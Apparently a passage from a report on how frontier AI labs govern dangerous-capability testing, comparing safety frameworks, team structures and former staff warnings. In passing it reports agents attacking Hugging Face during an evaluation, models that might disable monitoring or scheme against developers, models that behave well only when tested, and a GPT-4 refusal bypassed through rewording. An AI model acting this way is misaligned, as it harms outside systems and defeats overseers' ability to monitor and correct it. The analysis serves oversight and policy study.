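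The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That could be ordinary advice against wasted effort, or it could discourage the group from asking for a long delay.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without one. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it can't block a launch by refusing to finish its review. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person he designates, and that person decides how much remaining risk the company will accept.

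The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can review them and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which on paper gives it a veto. But the framework does not require the board's approval before a launch, nor does it require leaders to tell the board when they reject the group's advice. The veto therefore depends on what the directors know.

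OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations through an internal policy on raising concerns. OpenAI publishes an account of the tests and its reasons for releasing the model, but may redact this account to protect safety or intellectual property.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how quickly a lab can reach a finding. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold.

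This procedure is designed for planned releases and would be too slow if a model misbehaved during training. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a faster one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect a model's activity and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

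Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could continue for about an hour before anyone stops it. Still, the rule lets ordinary teams stop work without first going to the chief executive. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and everything Astra does with tools.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI called its first framework, from December 2023, a "living document" and revised it substantially in April 2025. The 2023 version had four levels, from Low to Critical, and allowed a model's release only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. The 2025 version drops the Low and Medium levels and this fixed limit. OpenAI can now release a model at High if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

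OpenAI had a reasonable technical argument for dropping the old limit. Testers used to apply it by rerunning the capability tests with the model's safeguards on, an approach OpenAI now calls flawed. A low score could reflect refusals that a determined attacker would get past. Testing each safeguard directly is more informative. But outsiders could check a released model's score against the old limit, and they have no comparable way to check a judgement that the risk is small enough.

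The other main changes were these:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Moved out of the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | An area for further research |
| Model autonomy | One tracked category | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication become areas for research |
| Safety drills | Part of the programme | A lower priority than continuous attacks on the safeguards by testers |
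| Documents for the advisory group | No standard pair of reports | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
| Dangerous releases by rivals | No explicit clause | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed comparison of the old and new texts, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that might act against the company's wishes during internal use, which the old text had covered in one sentence. But it objected that the framework does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

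That criticism seems fair, because a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk means little without a standard of proof. According to the same comparison, cyber is the only area where reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against the model itself. A model rated High in self-improvement could be doing much of the company's research, but the only requirement listed in the table is better security.

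OpenAI argued that the risk from persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions had to come from society. It said it would handle the rest through its rules on political use and its investigations of influence campaigns. Critics replied that no society could easily respond to a model persuasive enough to change a country's politics, and that a framework like OpenAI's exists to track such abilities before they become a problem.

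Legal requirements have since brought part of the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" among its four main risks. OpenAI describes its work on this risk as exploratory and still thinks that monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand. OpenAI now works with two thresholds for harm. The legal document's is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, much lower than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the standard OpenAI wrote for itself.

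### If a rival releases something dangerous

The clause on rivals was the most controversial addition. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

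OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards prevent less harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival gives away a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, blocking the same questions on ChatGPT would do little to stop a terrorist but would still inconvenience legitimate biologists.

Standards could fall in steps. If one company drops most of its safeguards, a second can relax its own and remain slightly stricter, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Every company except the first would still have followed the rule about being more protective. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way, in their study of twelve company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

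The duty to announce an adjustment is a useful check because it gives critics something to react to. But competitors can also affect ordinary launch reviews, where the advisory group already considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has no specific duty to announce that a rival's model changed that judgement.

### The unfinished revision of 2026

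OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company no longer considered the framework suited to the systems it was building, and that most of it dated from December 2023. The second claim seems odd because OpenAI reorganised the framework so heavily in 2025, although the basic idea of thresholds tied to safeguards comes from the original.

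In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When it placed Astra at that level on September 1, the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI described the safeguards it considered necessary for Astra in the same announcement, so it had some standard, but it was setting the standard for Critical models while preparing to launch one.

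The new version may put more weight on what happens inside the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) leaves open whether that summer's emergency measures will become permanent requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives some indication by setting out controls for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release.

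Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and leadership decides, just as with a launch. The person whose decisions the framework is meant to constrain can therefore change it, though the board can reverse the change. The legal document has a somewhat more formal process. Several named officers can propose changes, the legal department manages them, and OpenAI must publish material changes with its reasons within 30 days. It presents these changes to the board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval.

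### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the company follows its policy, a formal role that OpenAI's framework lacks. Under the versions of that policy in force in 2024 and 2025, the officer and the chief executive together approved major training and deployment decisions. They shared those decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

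The two also proposed changes to the policy, but the board had to consult the Trust and approve them before they took effect. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's. Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a serious risk.

The officer is still an insider. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large personal interest in the company's success. A founder may find it easier than a junior employee to tell the chief executive that a launch has to wait, but he may also be slower to recognize that a delay is needed.

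Version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and no longer promised to pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. It added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from its models.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. OpenAI's clause on rivals rests on similar reasoning but has a different trigger. OpenAI may lower a requirement after a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic may continue because a competitor is too close behind, even if it has released nothing dangerous. Since the leading labs are usually close together, Anthropic's condition is likely to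 apply much more often. The new reports give outsiders more information but don't replace a promise to stop.

### Decision rights at the other labs

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model comes close to a threshold, the company draws up a response plan and submits it to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council for approval. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 is more specific about the final step. Executive officers or their delegates decide on deployment after receiving the test results and a recommendation.

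Meta's framework from the same month leaves the decision to senior decision-makers, who consider evidence from internal and external researchers. xAI's 2025 framework provides for "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers, but is less clear about who could stop a launch.

| Lab and version | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who decides | Who can veto | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
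| OpenAI, 2025 | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Own staff; outsiders when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Chief executive or designee | Board | Board committee; staff on request; public in summary |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves | Own staff, with some outside testing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, by withholding approval | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust; public in summary |
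| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The company | Own staff, with some outside testing | Internal governance councils | Unclear | Governments, in some serious cases |
| Meta, 2025 | The company | Own staff and outside experts | Senior decision-makers | Unclear | Public, in general terms |
| Microsoft, 2025 | The company | Own staff, with some outside testing | Executive officers or delegates | Unclear beyond those officers | Public, in general terms |
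| xAI, 2025 | The company | Own staff, with some outside testing | Unclear | Unclear | Authorities, in some emergencies |

An "unclear" entry means that an employee or regulator would have trouble finding out from the published policy whom to persuade to stop a launch. The chief executive can presumably still stop one at any company.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues tried to measure such gaps systematically. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, they assessed twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings. For each criterion, they gave every company a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

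The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
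|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. It ought to be easiest to close there, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, mentioned something similar without much explanation. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

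The frameworks shared other weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Their plans for models that escape human control were mostly directions for research. Many policies used phrases like "may consider" at important points, including decisions to pause development.

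These scores depend heavily on the choice of standard. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also worked on the scoring study, so SaferAI was partly grading companies on how closely they followed its own proposal. The researchers acknowledge that an industry only a few years old was likely to do badly against rules from nuclear power. They scored what companies had put in writing, and a lab could behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They also looked more at whether a commitment was present than at its quality, and the scores involve subjective judgement.

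The peer ceiling avoids part of this problem because it compares companies only with what their competitors have already promised. A lab cannot easily argue that a commitment is impractical if a rival has made it. But the ranking is out of date. Anthropic came first with a policy it has since replaced, and the parts it dropped include the pledge to pause, one of the things the study looked for.

### The Preparedness team

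The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, was mainly responsible for carrying out the company's framework. Madry moved to other research at OpenAI in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then left the post during 2025 and became the company's head of recruiting. OpenAI advertised for a new head at the end of that year and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

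The team therefore had three heads in about two and a half years. Meanwhile, OpenAI closed two other groups that worked on the risks of advanced AI, the superalignment team in May 2024 and Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team that October. These closures show how easily management can reorganise this kind of work, but they don't show that dangerous-capability testing got worse, because neither group had the main responsibility for it.

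In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and a day later added a response from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin acknowledged that the site should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

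The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Each subject, such as biological or cyber risk, now has its own senior leader. OpenAI says the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin also noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

The dispute is over whether OpenAI still has a meaningful Preparedness team. The Financial Times described the work's new owners as senior staff within existing teams, while OpenAI maintains that the team remains. Both could be sincere if the company kept the team's name and people but moved its work. Organisation charts from before and after July would help settle this, as would knowing whether one person below Jain still oversees all the tests.

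Scandinaro's position is also unclear. OpenAI's statement named Jain and did not mention a head of Preparedness. This matters somewhat in practice because the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Head of Preparedness among the officers who may propose changes to it.

### One independent team or testers in every group?

The case for a separate team starts with incentives, because a tester who works for a product's manager has a reason not to delay that product. Even if everyone is honest, commercial pressure can influence many small choices, such as how hard to push a model or how to read a borderline score. Stelling and colleagues note that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to stop such pressure from overriding safety. For similar reasons, Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 an evaluation group outside the teams that build the models.

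A single team can also see how risks combine. For example, OpenAI warns in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which could undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce all the other risks. Suppose the biology specialists rely on monitoring to catch misuse, and the cyber specialists find that the model can disable it. Even if each group did its own job well, the biology safeguards would fail unless someone connected the two facts.

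The case for placing testers inside other teams is that biology and hacking require different expertise, and that a specialist working beside the people training a model will learn about a new ability sooner than someone waiting for a finished version. Embedded testers can also help fix what they find. A separate team may get late access, become a formality before launch, or find that researchers treat its requests as someone else's problem. OpenAI's rule for pausing suspicious activity within 30 minutes would hardly work if the people involved had to wait for a central department.

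Supporters of OpenAI's arrangement can also point out that the Safety Advisory Group still sees the reports from every area, which answers part of the worry about combined risks. But the group is a committee of company leaders, who presumably have other jobs, and it depends on what the testers send. It can ask for a deeper study if something looks wrong, but it is less likely to notice when nobody thought to run a particular test.

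The events of July 2026 don't settle the argument. By the Financial Times' own account, the Preparedness team still existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so having a dedicated team was not enough to prevent the attack. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not running monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Either a better-resourced central team or a cyber specialist working with the researchers who ran the test might have corrected that estimate.

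The two designs are partly compatible. A lab could put specialists in the research teams and have a small separate group choose the tests, repeat some of them and report directly to the board. The specialists would then have early access, and their managers would not control the only copy of the results. OpenAI's published rules provide for the specialists and for a board that can ask questions, but they don't provide for any group of testers to report directly to the board.

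## What have former evaluators and safety staff said?

Former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly say that the companies are moving faster than their safety work allows, and that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Some saw much more of this firsthand than others. Steven Adler, who led dangerous-capability evaluations at OpenAI, has described the testing in unusual detail, but newspapers most often quote predictions that AI could kill everyone.

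Most accounts mix four kinds of claim: events the person witnessed, judgements that safety work was inadequate, forecasts of catastrophe, and proposals. Colleagues or documents could confirm an event, for example that a content filter was inaccurate. A judgement that a company neglects safety may be well founded, but readers can't check it unless the person explains the reasons for it. Having worked at a lab helps less with forecasts, because they depend heavily on assumptions about future AI, and the merit of a proposal doesn't depend on who makes it.

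### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn quote from the post in their headline, and critics of the company still repeat the charge. Nolan quotes Leike as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". He took part in those disagreements, so his judgement is informed, though it concerns research priorities more than tests for dangerous capabilities. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on X that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

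Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher, had left a month earlier. That August he said nearly half of the OpenAI staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. Fortune, which interviewed him, named ten people who had left, including Leike and the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. The names make his claim more credible but don't confirm the proportion, which depends on whom he counted as part of the group.

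William Saunders, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in written testimony in September 2024 that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim could presumably be checked against the company's security records. He also credited OpenAI with pioneering parts of dangerous-capability testing, but thought it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss important capabilities in later models.

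### What Adler saw inside OpenAI

On January 27, 2025, Adler announced that he had left OpenAI in late 2024. His post on X was mostly judgements and forecasts. He called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", said that no lab had a solution to alignment, and wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family. He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible has rivals that can cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to go faster.

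Altman's comments the same day illustrate the point. Nolan reports that he welcomed the Chinese company DeepSeek as an "invigorating" new competitor and said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases.

Adler was far more concrete in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a two-hour interview with Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution, recorded in April 2025. He described four successive jobs at OpenAI. He joined in December 2020 to manage product safety, then led the deployment of GPT-4 up to the first approvals for early use. He next moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the dangerous-capability evaluations, and finally worked on preparing for AGI. He was never on the Preparedness team, but he worked on its framework while on the governance team.

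When he arrived, OpenAI had rules against certain uses but no general content policy, and its filter for harmful text was very inaccurate. One of his first projects was to recalibrate it. He also recalled that if another developer allowed some use of AI without a particular guardrail, OpenAI treated this as "a meaningful consideration" in deciding whether to allow it too.

Adler finds that reasoning fair enough in a single case but warns that every company can use it. His recollection suggests that competitors' choices influenced OpenAI's safety decisions well before the company added a clause on rivals to its Preparedness Framework in 2025.

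Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned a panel of skilled forecasters to predict how the style of the launch would affect public reception. The concern was that GPT-4 might speed up AI development everywhere. Adler described a split within the company between people who asked whether GPT-4 itself could cause harm and people who feared that it would start a race. More testing could help determine whether the model was harmful, but it did little for those worried about a race.

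Labenz, who had been one of OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4, recalled that OpenAI gave the testers a safety-trained version that it expected to refuse all requests in its banned categories. The model refused a question about killing as many people as possible, but answered once the testers rewrote it as part of a scripted dialogue. Adler agreed that the early refusals were "very brittle". He would like companies to publish how robust they expect their safeguards to be, because outsiders currently can't tell whether a company overlooked a failure or expected it and judged it acceptable.

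He said that most tests of language models at the time used multiple-choice questions with a single exact answer. He compared relying on them to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. His team tried to build longer, interactive tasks. It also separated each task from the "solver", its term for the strategy and tools a model uses to attempt the task. Testers could then give the same task to another company's model, or try again with better tools.

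That separation matters because a model can fail for trivial reasons. GPT-3.5, and sometimes GPT-4, failed tasks by misplacing brackets in a data format called JSON, even when the model might have been able to do the rest. Simple software could fix this. Adler added that published safety reports rarely describe such software in enough detail for readers to know how much it affected the score. He was also surprised that the labs duplicated so much of each other's work, and doubted that Toyota, Honda and Ford would each design their own crash tests from scratch.

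His most serious observation is that his colleagues at OpenAI seemed to take it on faith that AI systems that improve themselves wouldn't progress too quickly to control. He knew of no rigorous analysis behind that belief, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might have done one privately. He also said that even on the AGI Readiness team, he sometimes found it hard to learn which models were coming and what they would be able to do. Such an analysis may therefore have existed without his knowing.

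When nobody at a lab complains, Adler thinks it more likely that most employees don't know enough to object than that all is well. OpenAI's tighter control of information made this worse, although he said the controls had become less crude over time.

### Monitoring, and the "race to the top"

Adler published three essays containing proposals that month. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he asked labs to log every internal use of their frontier models, check the logs for signs that a model was scheming against its developers, and follow up on anything suspicious. He thought that as models improved, labs would probably need systems that could step in while a model was working.

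Adler was concerned that labs already used unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. A model could help to build the defences meant to contain it, and might weaken them. He compared a lab to a biology laboratory, where a leak endangers people outside the building. He argued as an informed outsider, using public materials, and didn't claim to have seen unmonitored use himself. OpenAI has since moved in this direction with the automated alerts it introduced in August 2026, though only after the attack on Hugging Face.

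Another essay, *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, published on April 30, takes its title from the hope that a careful company can succeed commercially and push its rivals to match its standards. In the subtitle, Adler called instead for minimum safety practices that "lift up the floor". He doesn't object to one lab being better than the others, but he told Labenz he worries about what happens to the companies that fall behind. Ideally, a company that was losing badly would drop out. If it believes that winning is extremely important, it may instead take bigger and bigger risks, and a more responsible leader can't stop it.

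Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause fits this concern. Anthropic was not desperately behind at the time, but it still made a safety commitment depend on its position in the race.

### A minimum testing period

On April 16, Adler proposed a minimum testing period for frontier AI. A lab that tests a model for an extra six weeks loses six weeks of sales and attention, and a rival may use the time to get ahead. The public gets most of the benefit of the extra testing, so even a lab that would like to test longer has a reason not to.

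A simple game illustrates the problem. Suppose two labs each choose to test for either eight weeks or two. In each pair of invented numbers below, the first is how good the result is for Lab A and the second is how good it is for Lab B.

| | Lab B tests for eight weeks | Lab B tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests for eight weeks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A tests for two weeks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

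Lab A scores higher by rushing whether Lab B tests for eight weeks (4 instead of 3) or rushes too (2 instead of 1). Lab B is in the same position, so both rush and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had tested properly. A binding minimum of eight weeks removes the option to rush, so each lab can be careful without worrying that the other will take advantage of it.

The figures assume that each lab would rather both labs test properly than both rush. Adler thinks this is true of at least some people at OpenAI, and expects that they have a safer course in mind that they feel unable to take. A lab that cared only about speed would see the minimum purely as a burden, and regulators would have to watch it much more closely.

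The simplest version of the rule would require a developer to spend a fixed time on safety testing before using or selling a new frontier model. Adler hopes that a fuller standard would also set minimums for the number of testers and the amount of computing power, and specify which harm scenarios labs must test and how. A time requirement alone guarantees very little, because a lab could run its usual tests in the first week and leave the model idle for the rest.

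In the interview, he said only "at least x time" and gave no length. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published three months later, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had much less. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists seven days for METR's work on GPT-4.5 in 2025. In 2026, SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5, and the British government's AI Security Institute had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. METR came closest to the European figure with GPT-5, getting access four weeks before release and spending three weeks on its evaluation.

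These figures need some caution because miclchen compiled them with an AI model's help, checked only some of them, and could include only evaluations whose length the companies or testers had disclosed. They also don't show how long the labs' own staff spent testing. Still, evaluators have little power to ask for more time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a complaint that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the companies give them access voluntarily, and that this leads to short testing periods.

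Adler calls his idea "far from a panacea", and he raised one of the most important objections himself. If the rule delayed only public release, a lab could keep a powerful model secret and use it internally for sensitive work. The public would learn about the model later but be no safer from its use inside the company. Adler would therefore start the period when a lab has a new leading model and allow only testing until it ends. This solves the problem in principle, but an inspector would need to see internal records to tell testing from ordinary work.

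Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, so a longer period of poorly contained tests could have created more opportunities for harm. A minimum testing period would also require containment rules.

It would also be hard to choose one length for every model. Twenty days might be excessive for a small update and far too short for a model with unfamiliar abilities. If small updates were exempt, a lab could reach a major advance through a series of them. But if every update restarted the clock, fixes for known safety problems might have to wait. A tiered rule based on how much a model's abilities had changed seems more sensible, though someone would have to measure the change before the main tests began.

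Foreign competitors are a problem for any national rule. An American minimum wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from rushing, and the same race would start again between the countries. But a minimum of a few weeks would set the leading companies back much less than an open-ended pause, so the objection is weaker against this proposal than against stronger ones.

Adler also discussed a more flexible alternative, California's failed bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to write a safety plan. A company could have been liable if it then behaved unreasonably and its model caused a catastrophe. Liability lets each company fit the testing to the model. But a court can act only after the harm, and the threat of liability may not make a company much more careful if it expects to avoid a catastrophe or couldn't pay the damages anyway. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued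 for federal rules instead, but Adler doubted that it would have supported a federal version.

### The court brief and the New York Times article

In April 2025, Adler and 11 other former OpenAI employees also filed an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Amicus briefs let people who aren't parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. The group opposed OpenAI's plan at the time to end its nonprofit's control of the business.

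Speaking for himself, Adler said that people had relied on the promise of nonprofit control when deciding whether to work at OpenAI. His own job interviews included questions about its charter. In one clause that drew him to the company, OpenAI said it would consider joining forces with a like-minded rival close to AGI so that the two wouldn't race each other. Other former staff could confirm these events.

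OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would continue to exist with ample resources. Adler replied that this avoided the issue, since a rich nonprofit without control couldn't hold back the business. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control after all. The Cognitive Revolution's host thought this looked like a clear win for Adler's side, though he noted that reactions elsewhere ranged from cautious optimism to cynicism.

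In October 2025, Adler wrote about his first job at OpenAI in The New York Times. OpenAI had announced it would allow erotica for adult users and said it had dealt with serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT. Adler recalled handling disturbing sexual content on the company's platform in 2021 and asked OpenAI to publish evidence that things had improved. He made the same complaint as in his essays on testing, that the public has to take the company's word on safety, though the article has little to do with bioweapons or hacking.

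### The warnings of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who headed research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but didn't give a specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew adds that he felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Without an example, readers can't tell whether he meant a rushed safety decision or something more ordinary.

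That same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was introducing ads in ChatGPT. She feared the company would come to exploit what users had told it in confidence. Tech Brew covered both departures together. Hitzig's privacy concern is serious, but it isn't evidence about dangerous-capability testing.

Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention when he left Anthropic in September. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence and acting irresponsibly.

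Coxon could know at first hand what his colleagues believed, and Anthropic's head of alignment confirmed his account. Fortune (2026) reports that the head of alignment called Coxon "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This confirms that senior people hold the belief, but not that they are right. The Financial Express later attributed the estimate to Anthropic itself, which gives one employee's opinion more authority than it had.

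Anthropic said publicly that the industry needed a lawful, verifiable way to jointly pace the release of powerful models. TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly called on governments to make international coordination a top priority. In these statements, both accept much of Coxon's concern about racing, but neither responds to his charge that the companies are behaving irresponsibly now.

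Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a similar warning as he joined the company's board and safety committee, on the same day that Coxon's statement was making headlines. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting humans to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment. His new role gave him some formal power to act on the concern, which those who had just left no longer had.

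In *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* (The Atlantic, October 3, 2026), David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. He told NPR, in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that this had worked well for chatbots, but he thinks it is too risky for agents that can act in the world, because some of their mistakes may be impossible to undo.

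Robinson wants labs to have the kind of redundancy found at airports and nuclear plants. If a tired aircraft mechanic ticks the wrong box, other checks should stop the mistake from causing a crash. He also wants labs to bring in safety experts from these industries and calls for "new science" to keep autonomous systems under control. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he warned that a model might recognise an alignment test, behave well to get a good score and then act differently in real use.

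The passages that reporters quoted describe surprisingly few events from inside OpenAI, given his position. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes, a later failure of an AI "kill switch". Neither example shows how the company handled a borderline test result or what it left out of a safety report, though he could presumably say more about both than almost anyone.

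The Indian Express printed Robinson's charge alongside a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds back models when necessary. OpenAI did pause a major training run that August, but it did so after the attack on Hugging Face, and that timing is close to the pattern Robinson was criticising.

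Geoffrey Irving published a warning in Time on the same day. He had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by then was chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit research organisation. He put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The Financial Express notes that critics call such claims unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. That seems too strong, since people can debate the assumptions behind a forecast and watch for early signs that it is wrong. But readers can't choose between 50% and, say, 5% on the basis of Irving's career alone.

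Nearly all the prominent accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Irving used to work at DeepMind, but the widely quoted part of his essay is about AI in general. Entrepreneur mentions people leaving xAI with safety concerns, and the public debate includes even less from Meta. The small number of accounts shouldn't count in those companies' favour, as it could equally reflect smaller safety teams, more cautious employees or less press interest.

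### What kinds of claim they made

The table sorts the best-known parts of each account. A dash means that a kind of claim was absent or minor there.

| Account | Events witnessed | Judgements | Forecasts | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Long disagreement with leaders | Products came before safety | — | — |
| Kokotajlo, August 2024 | Departure of nearly half the staff on long-term risks | — | — | — |
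| Saunders, September 2024 | Security weaknesses that exposed models to theft | Deployment came before rigour | Tests may miss dangerous abilities | — |
| Adler's announcement, January 2025 | — | No lab has solved alignment | Humanity may not survive the race | Candour about the regulation needed |
| Adler's essays and interview, April 2025 | Weak filter; influence of rivals; design of tests; restricted information | Voluntary testing is inadequate | Very dangerous abilities may come soon | Minimum testing period; internal monitoring; shared tests |
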